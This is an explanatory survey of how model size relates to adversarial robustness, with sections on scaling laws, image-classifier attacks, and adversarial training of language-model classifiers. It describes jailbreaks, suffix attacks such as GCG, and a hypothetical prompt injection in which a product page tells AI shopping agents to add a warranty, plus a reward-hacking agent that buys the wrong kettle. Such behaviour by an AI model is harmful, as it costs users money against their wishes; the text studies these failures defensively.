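# Model size, robustness, and how a model's picture of the world can lead to unintended actions

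## What is being compared: size, robustness, world models and unintended actions

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these values by training the network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. A model's size, or scale, usually means its number of parameters. Larger models have tended to be more capable, answering harder questions and writing longer programs. Many now work as agents, which choose actions over several steps in an environment such as a web browser.

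Researchers still dispute two questions about these models. The first is whether a larger model is also more robust, meaning harder to fool on purpose and steadier in conditions unlike its training. The second is whether a model's internal representation of the world can itself lead to actions that nobody asked for. A theorem connects the two questions by showing that an agent that stays competent under enough changes to its environment must have learned a model of that environment. Both questions also depend on words that researchers use loosely, especially "larger".

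### Parameters, data and compute

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens the network processes in training (D), or the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run (C, for compute). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, so choosing N and D also determines C. For each token, the forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

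N and D could in principle vary independently, but there is a good reason to raise them together. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by a number, the loss, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) describes how loss depends on both quantities across more than 400 trained models. With the fitted constants, the relation is roughly:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

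The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as parameters grow and the last term shrinks as data grow, so if a developer adds only parameters, most of the remaining removable loss soon comes from too little data. The advice in the 2022 paper was to double the training tokens whenever model size doubles, which led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling both quadruples the training compute.

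Not everyone follows it, and the exceptions show that you can learn little about a model from its parameter count alone. The compute column below applies 6ND to three well-known models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
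| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla, the smallest model in the table, took the most compute. It is a quarter of Gopher's size, but it has a lower loss by the formula (1.94 against 1.99) and did better on a wide range of tests. Anyone who plotted a behavior of these three models against "scale" would get opposite slopes depending on which column they used for scale.

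A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its network on any given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so either figure is a defensible measure of its size. Developers can also use more test-time compute, which is computation done while answering, for example on longer written reasoning. With enough of it, a small model sometimes beats a bigger one. Training after the text-prediction stage matters too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Two products from one company can differ in all these ways at once, and outsiders often cannot check. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*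 (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as crediting many recent gains to better algorithms and not only to more compute.

A size sweep, an experiment on models of different sizes built by the same recipe, removes most of these differences. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced eight models for this purpose, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens of public text in the same order. Compute and the number of tokens per parameter still change with the parameter count, N. If we exclude the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers, as Biderman and colleagues recommend, the largest model took about 600 times the compute of the smallest and saw about 26 tokens per parameter, compared with some 16,000 for the smallest. We can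 therefore use Pythia to study the effect of size with fixed data, but not with a fixed compute budget.

A single training run at each size also cannot separate the effect of size from luck, because training starts from random values. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs with different random starts at each of five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters. Comparing models from different developers is harder still, because a steep improvement from a small model to a big one may only mean that the small one was poor for its size, as *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) illustrates.

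A result about model size can be descriptive or causal. "Larger models do X more" describes existing models, which may be all that matters to a customer choosing between two products. "Size causes X" is a claim about what would happen if a developer changed the parameter count and kept everything else the same. Developers need the causal claim to forecast the next model or to decide whether money is better spent on parameters or on safety training, but a chart of released models supports only the descriptive claim.

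### Two kinds of robustness

Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone attacks its inputs or when those inputs differ from its training data. For example, a spammer might add a string of odd tokens to the end of an advertisement and get it past a company's email filter. This is an adversarial attack, an input changed on purpose to make the model err. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) favor this type of attack in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* because a few extra tokens are unlikely to change the right answer, which here is that the advertisement is spam.

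Now suppose nobody attacks the filter, but the company opens an office in Lisbon and genuine Portuguese invoices go to the spam folder because the training emails were all in English. This is distribution shift, which means that the data in use differ from the training data. An attacker searches for the emails the filter handles worst, but nobody chose these invoices for being hard to classify. A filter could therefore cope well with unfamiliar invoices and still be fooled by a determined spammer.

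The best-known attack on chat models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. A common defense is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, then train it on the attacked inputs paired with the correct responses.

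The usual measure of an attack is its success rate. For tasks with two possible labels, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the share of examples the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Cases the model already got wrong do not count, because those errors may reflect a lack of ability rather than the attack. Suppose two filters each sort 200 emails and an attacker then modifies all 200. The emails a filter got wrong before the attack stay wrong, but they do not count as successes for the attacker.

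| | Correct before attack | Of these, wrong after attack | Attack success rate | Wrong after attack, all 200 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger filter | 180 | 45 | 45/180 = 25% | 65/200 = 32.5% |
| Smaller filter | 120 | 30 | 30/120 = 25% | 110/200 = 55% |

The two filters are equally easy to fool, as measured by attack success rate. The larger one looks far more robust in the last column only because it is better at sorting email. The correction is imperfect because the two rates come from different sets of emails, and the smaller filter's 120 correct cases are probably the easier ones. The comparison is cleanest when both models do well before any attack. For chat models, Howe and colleagues apply the same logic to refusals by attacking only with harmful requests that the model had initially refused.

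### World models and probes

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular kettle online for no more than 40 dollars. The agent reads a page, clicks something, reads the next page, and so on. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each click. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. On a given page, the policy might assign 95% probability to "add to cart" and spread the rest over other buttons.

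A world model represents the state of an environment and how actions change it. For the shopping agent, the state includes the contents of the cart and the total price, and the model predicts how a click will change them. Oh (2026) gives a human example in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*: someone who sees a photograph of a diver in mid-air infers a pool below the frame, expects a splash, and understands what would happen if the pool were empty. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic World Modeling* that computer-vision researchers often apply the term to video generators and judge them by how good the frames look, while reinforcement-learning researchers judge a world model by whether it leads to better decisions, which is the test that matters for unintended actions.

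In some agents, the world model is a separate simulator that takes the current page and a proposed click and returns a predicted next page. A planner uses the simulator to try out purchases from several shops and compare the predicted totals before clicking on anything real.

A language model has no such component, yet it may contain much of the same information. Zhu explains how ordinary training could put it there. Suppose a shopping session is written as one long sequence of task, page, click, page, click, and a network is trained to predict each item from everything before it. The network learns a policy by predicting the clicks and learns what follows from a click by predicting the pages, using the same parameters for both. A network that produces plausible-looking sessions can still predict badly what an unusual click would do, or where twenty clicks in a row would lead.

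The standard tool for finding an implicit world model is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact out of a network's internal activity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simple version that most work still builds on. To learn whether a shopping agent's network keeps track of the cart, a researcher would run the network on a thousand pages, record the activity h at one layer each time, and label each record "cart empty" or "cart not empty". The probe has the form g(Wh + b), and the researcher fits the weights W and the offset b on some of the records, then tests the probe on the others. If it predicts their labels well, the activity at that layer contains information about whether the cart is empty.

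*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that finding information with a probe does not by itself show that the network uses that information to make decisions. A more complex probe may also compute the answer itself from pieces of information that the network never combines, a risk that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses. If a probe fails, either the information is missing or the probe was too simple to extract it.

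### Four causes of an unintended action

An unintended action is one that neither the designer nor the user wanted. Suppose the kettle errand goes wrong and the user gets an unwelcome charge. The charge could have at least four quite different explanations, though the bank statement may look much the same in each case.

Suppose an AI agent is buying a kettle, and the seller has hidden a line of text in the product page instructing any AI agent to add a three-year warranty. The agent adds it. This is prompt injection, a failure of robustness in which an attacker's input changes what the agent does. Without the hidden line, the agent would have bought the kettle with no warranty.

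**A wrong picture of the world.** The agent's world model predicts that "Buy now" leads to a confirmation page, where the agent could still check the delivery cost. In this shop, the button immediately places the order with express delivery, which costs 30 dollars. There was no attack, and the agent was pursuing the right goal. Planning can make such errors worse. An agent that compares 500 offers in a simulator and picks the one with the lowest predicted total will tend to choose an offer whose delivery cost the simulator has underestimated, because underestimates make offers look cheaper. Choosing a plan because the world model overrates it is called model exploitation.

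An agent can have an accurate picture of the world and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, a shopping agent that was rewarded for completed orders during training is asked to buy a particular kettle. It correctly represents the kettle as sold out, but orders a different one because any completed order earned reward. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing the intended task. A better world model would not fix this and could make it worse by helping the agent find orders that go through.

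**Random error** happens because the policy is a probability distribution, so the agent occasionally takes an unlikely action. Given the same page and request, it might order one kettle in 97 of 100 runs and four kettles in the other three. Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

Real incidents are harder to sort into one of these categories than the tidy cases suggest. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs he had not asked for. Smith's agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photograph of the shopping list. When Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs, the agent wrote that it must have added them for no reason. One purchase cannot establish that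 the error was random, even though it sounds random. If the agent added eggs every time it processed that photograph, the fault would lie in its reading of the list. An agent's own account after the event is weak evidence either way. Repeating the task would provide more evidence, as would removing suspicious text from the page or supplying the correct delivery cost to see whether the purchase changes.

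Records can help identify some causes of unintended actions. When a buyer disputes a transaction, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the subject of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), can show what information each participant had. That could expose a planted instruction, but it is unlikely to reveal that the agent learned the wrong goal in training. The causes can also combine. For example, a seller who posts a false price attacks the agent by corrupting its picture of the world.

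The distinctions matter when comparing models by size because there is no reason to expect all four to change together. Extra parameters might well improve an agent's predictions about delivery costs without changing what its training rewarded. A study that counted only unwanted purchases could find no difference between a small agent and a large one, even if one cause of those purchases was rarer in the large agent and another was more common.

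## Image classifiers: how extra capacity can reduce sensitivity to small changes

Image classifiers are a simple way to study whether model size affects robustness, because we can measure exactly how much an attacker changes an image. In theory, extra parameters could help a classifier withstand such changes, and larger classifiers tend to hold up somewhat better in tests. But when an attacker can study the network, how developers trained it matters far more than its size.

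### Why a small change can flip an answer

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier turns these numbers into a single score, positive for cat and negative for dog, and gives a certain cat photograph a score of +1. In the usual attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change every number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, and people often fail to notice the change.

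Suppose also that moving any one number by a full unit would shift the score by 0.02. Moving one number by 8/255 then shifts the score by only 0.0006. But an attacker who knows which direction lowers the score for each number can move all 3,072 at once, and the shifts add up to about 1.9. The score drops from +1 to −0.9, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. If the same small changes have random directions, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. A classifier can therefore be barely affected by random noise and still be easy to attack.

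Real networks are less regular than this, and the most harmful direction shifts as the image changes. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, therefore works in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes how the classifier's error depends on each number in the image, moves every number slightly in the direction that raises the error, and returns any that have passed the limit to it.

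The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. For any two images x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. An attacker who wants to flip a photograph that scores +1 must move it by at least 1/L. If L is 1, that is a full unit, but if L is 10, a move of 0.1 might be enough. So a small constant is a guarantee, while a large one is only a warning, since the steepest change may lie far from any real photograph.

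Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for this weakness. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave more than 90% probability to a class such as cat, repeating this many times to map the region of images that the network labels "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each class region extended along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas the real photographs in a class varied along only 10 to 20. A region that extends along so many dimensions passes close to nearly every image, including images of other classes, such as dogs. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions withstood attacks better, which fits the explanation but does not show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

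### The universal law of robustness

A network with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit all of them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes many more. If a network with p parameters closely fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

√(nd/p)

This leaves out logarithmic terms and a factor for how far the network fits the noise. With n = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, nd is 1 billion. A network with 10 million parameters then needs a constant of at least about √100 = 10, and one with 1 billion parameters needs at least about 1. These figures assume inputs are scaled so that unrelated examples lie roughly one unit apart. On that scale, the cat-or-dog classifier above would have a constant of about 25.

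The proof compares how hard the data are to fit with how many functions the network can represent. Take one fixed function with constant L and suppose the labels are random, either +1 or −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average value on almost all inputs, a property related to isoperimetry. It is therefore unlikely to be near +1 on half the examples and near −1 on the other half, and its chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting. Rearranging this gives the law.

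The theorem requires the labels to contain some random noise, as they would if annotators disagreed about blurry photographs. The network must fit these labels with an error below the noise level, which means it has memorized some of the noise. The inputs must have the concentration property used in the proof, or be a mixture of groups that do, and the parameters must not be extremely large. Theorists are still working on these conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) address the conditions on the data, while *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

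Because the law is only a lower bound, a large network can be robust but need not be. The billion-parameter network in the example could have a constant of 1 or of 500, and the theorem does not establish which one ordinary training would produce. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit exists once p reaches about nd, by constructing a function with a smooth bump of the right height at every training example. But that function just stores the training set and returns zero for any image far from it, so it would be useless on new photographs.

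Small networks can also avoid the law's bound if developers stop training them before they memorize the noise. But distillation, in which developers train a small network to copy a large one, leaves the small network subject to nearly the same bound.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply the formula to real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. The right d is probably the number of ways in which real images vary, which is much smaller than the number of pixel values. For ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs, their guess for d implies a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which would make nd only about 560 million. While estimates of d differ this much, we cannot use the law to determine whether ImageNet classifiers are too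 small.

### A bound for linear transformers

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derive a bound in the other direction: a ceiling on the harm an adversary can do. Their subject is the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Each task is a linear regression, in which hidden weights turn d input numbers into an output with some noise, and the prompt contains N worked examples. The adversary shifts the distribution of the hidden weights by a distance of up to ρ. The model's expected error is then at most

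error without the shift + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

Here m is the width of each attention head, the component that relates parts of the prompt to one another, and not the number of parameters. While the first penalty dominates, quadrupling the width of the heads doubles the shift the model can safely tolerate.

The result covers a single layer with simplified, linear attention, trained to its optimum on Gaussian data. Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, but the factor √(d/m), the only source of the size effect, enters the proof as a scaling assumption. That assumption is hard to reconcile with another step in the paper, where the optimal model makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a textbook formula that does not contain m. The second penalty also does not shrink with m, so the bound cannot guarantee that tolerance keeps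 growing as √m.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a looser test on 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They flipped some of the labels in the prompt's examples and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. Larger models often tolerated more flipped labels, but in the Qwen2.5 family the 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more than the 7-billion one. Tolerance also correlated with accuracy on unflipped prompts at 0.90. Some models were below the 70% threshold before any labels were flipped, so part of the larger models' advantage is that they could do the task in the first place.

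### What larger classifiers withstand

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Averaging over six kinds of altered image, they fitted this relation, in percent:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

Under the formula, a tenfold increase in size lowers the attack success rate by 13.39 percentage points, for example from about 34% for a network with 100 million parameters to about 21% for one with a billion.

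Only three of the six categories of attack are deliberate: two families of geometric masks laid over the image and a set of manipulations with inserted objects. The other three are random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness; ImageNet-C, which consists of corruptions such as noise and blur; and ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as artworks and other renditions and is closer to natural distribution shift. None of the six uses the network's gradients to search for the most damaging change. As the cat example showed, a network's response to random changes can be a poor guide to its response to optimized ones, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

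The 36 models also came from different developers who trained them in different ways, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of size. Larger models tended to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 12.53-point drop in attack success rate, compared with only 0.46 points for a tenfold increase in data. That fit still leaves out architecture and data quality, which can matter as much as size. Swinv2-L, with 198 million parameters, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, while the size formula predicts about 30%, a difference as large as the predicted benefit of a tenfold increase in size.

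ResNet50, a small network, initially did badly on masked images. After further training on a mixture in which half the images had masks, it came close to human accuracy on masked images, with no extra parameters. The improvement carried over to masks with new shapes but not new colors.

### Attacks optimized against the network

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, is the usual reference for optimized attacks. It uses AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks, and ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under attack. Unlike an attack success rate, robust accuracy counts images the network got wrong before the attack as errors. Four CIFAR-10 entries can be used to compare the effects of model size and training. Their parameter counts come from *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*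 (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023).

| Network | Parameters | Training | Accuracy before attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | Adversarial, 2021 recipe | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 266 million | Adversarial, same 2021 recipe | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | Adversarial, 2024 recipe | 92.16% | 67.73% |

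Adversarial training raised the smaller network's accuracy under attack from zero to 63%. Making the network about seven times larger added less than three points, and a better training recipe then put the small network ahead of the large one. With the 2021 recipe, the extra size lowered the attack success rate only from 27.6% to 25.5%.

In adversarial training on images, the developer usually creates the attacked inputs by running several steps of projected gradient descent against the current network for every batch. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much compute, so researchers wanted to know how much adding even more would help.

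Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, the number of attack steps, the training loss and the amount of data. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute grew only as compute to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times the compute would raise a score of 60% to about 61.4%. They concluded that scaling compute alone may not solve the problem of robustness. When they tried to repeat one published recipe, their network scored 3.6 points below the original result. That gap is larger than the one between the 36-million and 266-million-parameter networks in the table, so small differences between sizes should be interpreted cautiously.

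Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that robustness could be improved further, mostly by allocating compute differently. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula of the same form as the loss formula for language models. With high-quality synthetic images, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder. A larger training run then set a record of 73.71%.

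Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance at sorting these small images into ten classes would take about 10³⁰ operations, more than a million times Chinchilla's training compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used little more than 10²² operations in total, and it assumes the training methods of 2024. The ceiling plausibly exists because the attack sometimes changes what an image shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some had become convincing pictures of something else. Without those 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49%, against an estimated 96.46% for people.

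Howe and colleagues, who study adversarial training in language models, also read both papers as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution, at least in vision. The leaderboard has changed little since then, and 73.71% was still the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as of April 2026. A method called MeanSparse initially scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best figure was 42.66%.

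ImageNet's larger photographs are a harder problem, and the standard attack on them has a tighter limit of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models in the RobustBench catalogue with ordinary classifiers. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet was 62.12%, and adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unattacked images than ordinary networks with the same architecture. The strongest sign that scale can still help comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which raised the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points using a much larger network and a web-scale image collection. Because the network and the data grew together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra parameters.

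## Language model classifiers: attack and defense across sizes

For image classifiers, adversarial training mattered much more than extra parameters. The most thorough comparison of language models across sizes suggests the same, but it also shows that size affects how much a model gains from each round of adversarial training. In that study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Howe and colleagues attacked and defended text classifiers with 8 million to 14 billion parameters and recorded how much compute the attacks and defenses used.

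### Why classifiers allow a fair comparison

Small language models do few tasks well enough for a fair comparison of attack success rates, so Howe and colleagues turned language models into classifiers. They replaced the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a label, then trained each model on 20,000 labeled examples. They used ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Replacing the last layer shrinks the smallest Pythia model to 7.6 million parameters.

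The table gives the six tasks and the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers reached before any attack.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are identical | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
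| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |

On Spam and PasswordMatch, a model 1,500 times smaller performs almost as well before the attack, so a difference under attack is hard to attribute to ability. The comparison is weaker on Helpful and Harmless. Guessing would score about 50% on those tasks, so many of the answers counted as correct before the attack are probably lucky guesses that almost any disturbance could flip.

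A seventh task used chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had to refuse harmful requests in their own words, and another language model judged the replies. Before any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave the desired response to only 55.6% of these requests, compared with 98.1% for the largest model. Only the three largest models exceeded 90%, so few sizes can be compared on equal terms.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The simplest tries random strings until one works or it reaches a set limit. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, so the attacker needs access to the parameters. BEAST builds its string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates, and needs only the model's outputs.

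### Without a defense, size helps on some tasks only

The effect of model size on robustness varied by task, so testing only one task would have been misleading. On film reviews, larger Pythia models were much harder to fool, with GCG's success rate falling from almost 100% against the smallest model to less than 20% against the largest. On Spam, attack success rose between the models with 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters. On WordLength, size made no difference.

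The effect of size was no more consistent in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Larger size seemed to help somewhat on IMDB and Harmless, did not help on Spam, and had no clear effect on Helpful. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

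The chat models were the exception, becoming more robust at every step up in size. But unlike the classifiers, they had already received safety training. Howe and colleagues think the larger models had learned more from that training. This is plausible given the results below, but the chat experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of safety training.

The attacker's budget had a much more regular effect than model size. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

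ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a

The left side is the odds of success, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. If a is 0.5, quadrupling the compute doubles the odds, which raises a success rate of 2% to about 4%, or one of 50% to about 67%. Larger Pythia models usually had a smaller a under GCG, so extra compute helped the attacker less. This did not hold on PasswordMatch or WordLength, and on Spam, extra compute helped the BEAST attack more against larger models.

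Because success keeps rising with compute, a low attack success rate may mean that the attacker stopped early. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages for a search query, to withstand small edits to words and characters. A modest search for damaging edits then succeeded only 9% of the time, but a longer and wider search succeeded 78% of the time.

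### Adversarial training, round by round

Howe and colleagues trained the already trained classifiers further in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples using the current model and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, which in the first round were 200 attacked examples from the pool and 800 ordinary ones. The number of attacked examples rose by 200 each round until it reached 800. From then on, they favored attacked examples that were recent or that the model still got badly wrong.

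They also made the attack stronger as training went on, from 8 optimization steps to 64, because the model soon learns to resist a weak attack, which then stops producing useful training examples. They used 128 steps for the final test.

Adversarial training worked at every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. The defense also used little compute compared with pretraining, the original text-prediction stage. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute had succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

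Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more compute in a larger model, because both the attack and the training run the whole network. If a model with ten times the parameters needs half as many rounds, the total compute is still five times higher. Howe and colleagues therefore describe larger models as more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. A developer short of good attacked examples would prefer the larger model, while one short of compute might not. Large models that began with an advantage kept it during training but did not extend it.

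Real attackers may use a different attack from the one the developer trained against. Training against GCG also protected models of every size from BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against random strings gave much less protection against GCG, lowering its success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and doing little for larger ones.

Model size mattered more when Howe and colleagues moved the attack string away from the end of the text, where it had been during training. When they inserted it 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, while some of the smaller ones barely improved however long they trained. When the string came at the very start, no model was reliably protected, although this test took a lot of compute and they ran it only once per model. Larger models may have learned something somewhat more general than "ignore odd tokens at the end".

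### When both sides double their spending

More compute helps both sides, so Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both spend more. For each model, they plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, A, against the compute spent on adversarial training, D. On logarithmic axes, a straight line with slope s means that

A = k · D^s

where k is a constant. When the defender doubles D, the attacker must multiply A by 2^s to stay at 2%. With a slope of 1, that is exactly double, and neither side gains.

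For Pythia on Spam, the slope was below 1 at every size. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and an attacker needs 10 units of compute to reach 2% after the defender has used 100.

| Defender has spent | Attacker needs for 2% success | Attacker has, if both sides keep doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 14 | 20 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 160 |

After four doublings, the attacker has four times the compute needed for a 2% success rate, so the attack will succeed more than 2% of the time. The defender's spending still helps, but it has risen sixteenfold to make the attack four times as expensive.

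We can't tell from the slope which side uses more compute in total, because the attack figure is for a single input, while a defender trains the model once and protects it on every input. A spammer who had to optimize a separate string for each of 10,000 emails would need 10,000 times the compute of a single attack. One string that worked on all of them would take much less.

The curves for larger models lay higher and further to the left, meaning that attackers needed more compute for a given amount of defense. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Part of the shift may only reflect that larger models take more compute to run, including for the attacker. The projection is also based on one attack and one defense. The slope was even less favorable to the defender when the attack changed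 after training, while finding attacked examples with less compute could make it more favorable.

### How fast the cost of defense grows

A developer planning a larger model might want a more practical number: how much will it cost to make that model as safe as the current one? Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calls this cost the alignment burden, B, and proposes that it follows a power law in the number of parameters, N:

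B(N) = aN^α

The burden is defined for a particular problem, training method and fixed safety target, such as an attack success rate of at most 10%. The constant a sets its overall level, and the exponent α sets how quickly it grows with model size. With α = 0.6, the burden of making a model safe is 10^0.6, or about four times, as large for a model ten times larger.

Whether that is good for the developer depends on how its budget grows with model size. Canale assumes by default that the budget is proportional to N, so the break-even exponent is 1. If the training text is fixed, as in Pythia, a model ten times larger uses ten times the pretraining compute but needs only four times the compute for defense. Defense compute relative to pretraining compute therefore falls to 40% of its previous level.

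If the budget grows as N^β, the break-even exponent is β. Developers who follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter raise training compute in proportion to N², so a safety budget set as a fixed share of that compute would keep up with any exponent below 2. But if a safety team's budget stays flat, the break-even exponent is 0, and even growth of N^0.6 in the compute needed for safety is a mounting problem. Canale uses "scaling helps" to mean that the exponent is clearly below break-even, though the absolute amount of compute needed can still rise.

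Canale estimated α from the adversarial-training data that Howe and colleagues had released, and publicly registered the targets and analysis before looking at the outcomes, which prevents an analyst from trying several targets and reporting the most striking one. The main analysis covered eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, on Spam, with two training runs each. The burden was all the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until GCG's success rate fell to 10% and stayed there at the next check.

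The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The training required fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42, which agrees with the finding that larger models need fewer. The exponents for the other tasks were also below 1: 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength, though the WordLength estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The exponent depends on the defense as well as the model, and none could be estimated for training against random strings because no model of any size reached the 10% target.

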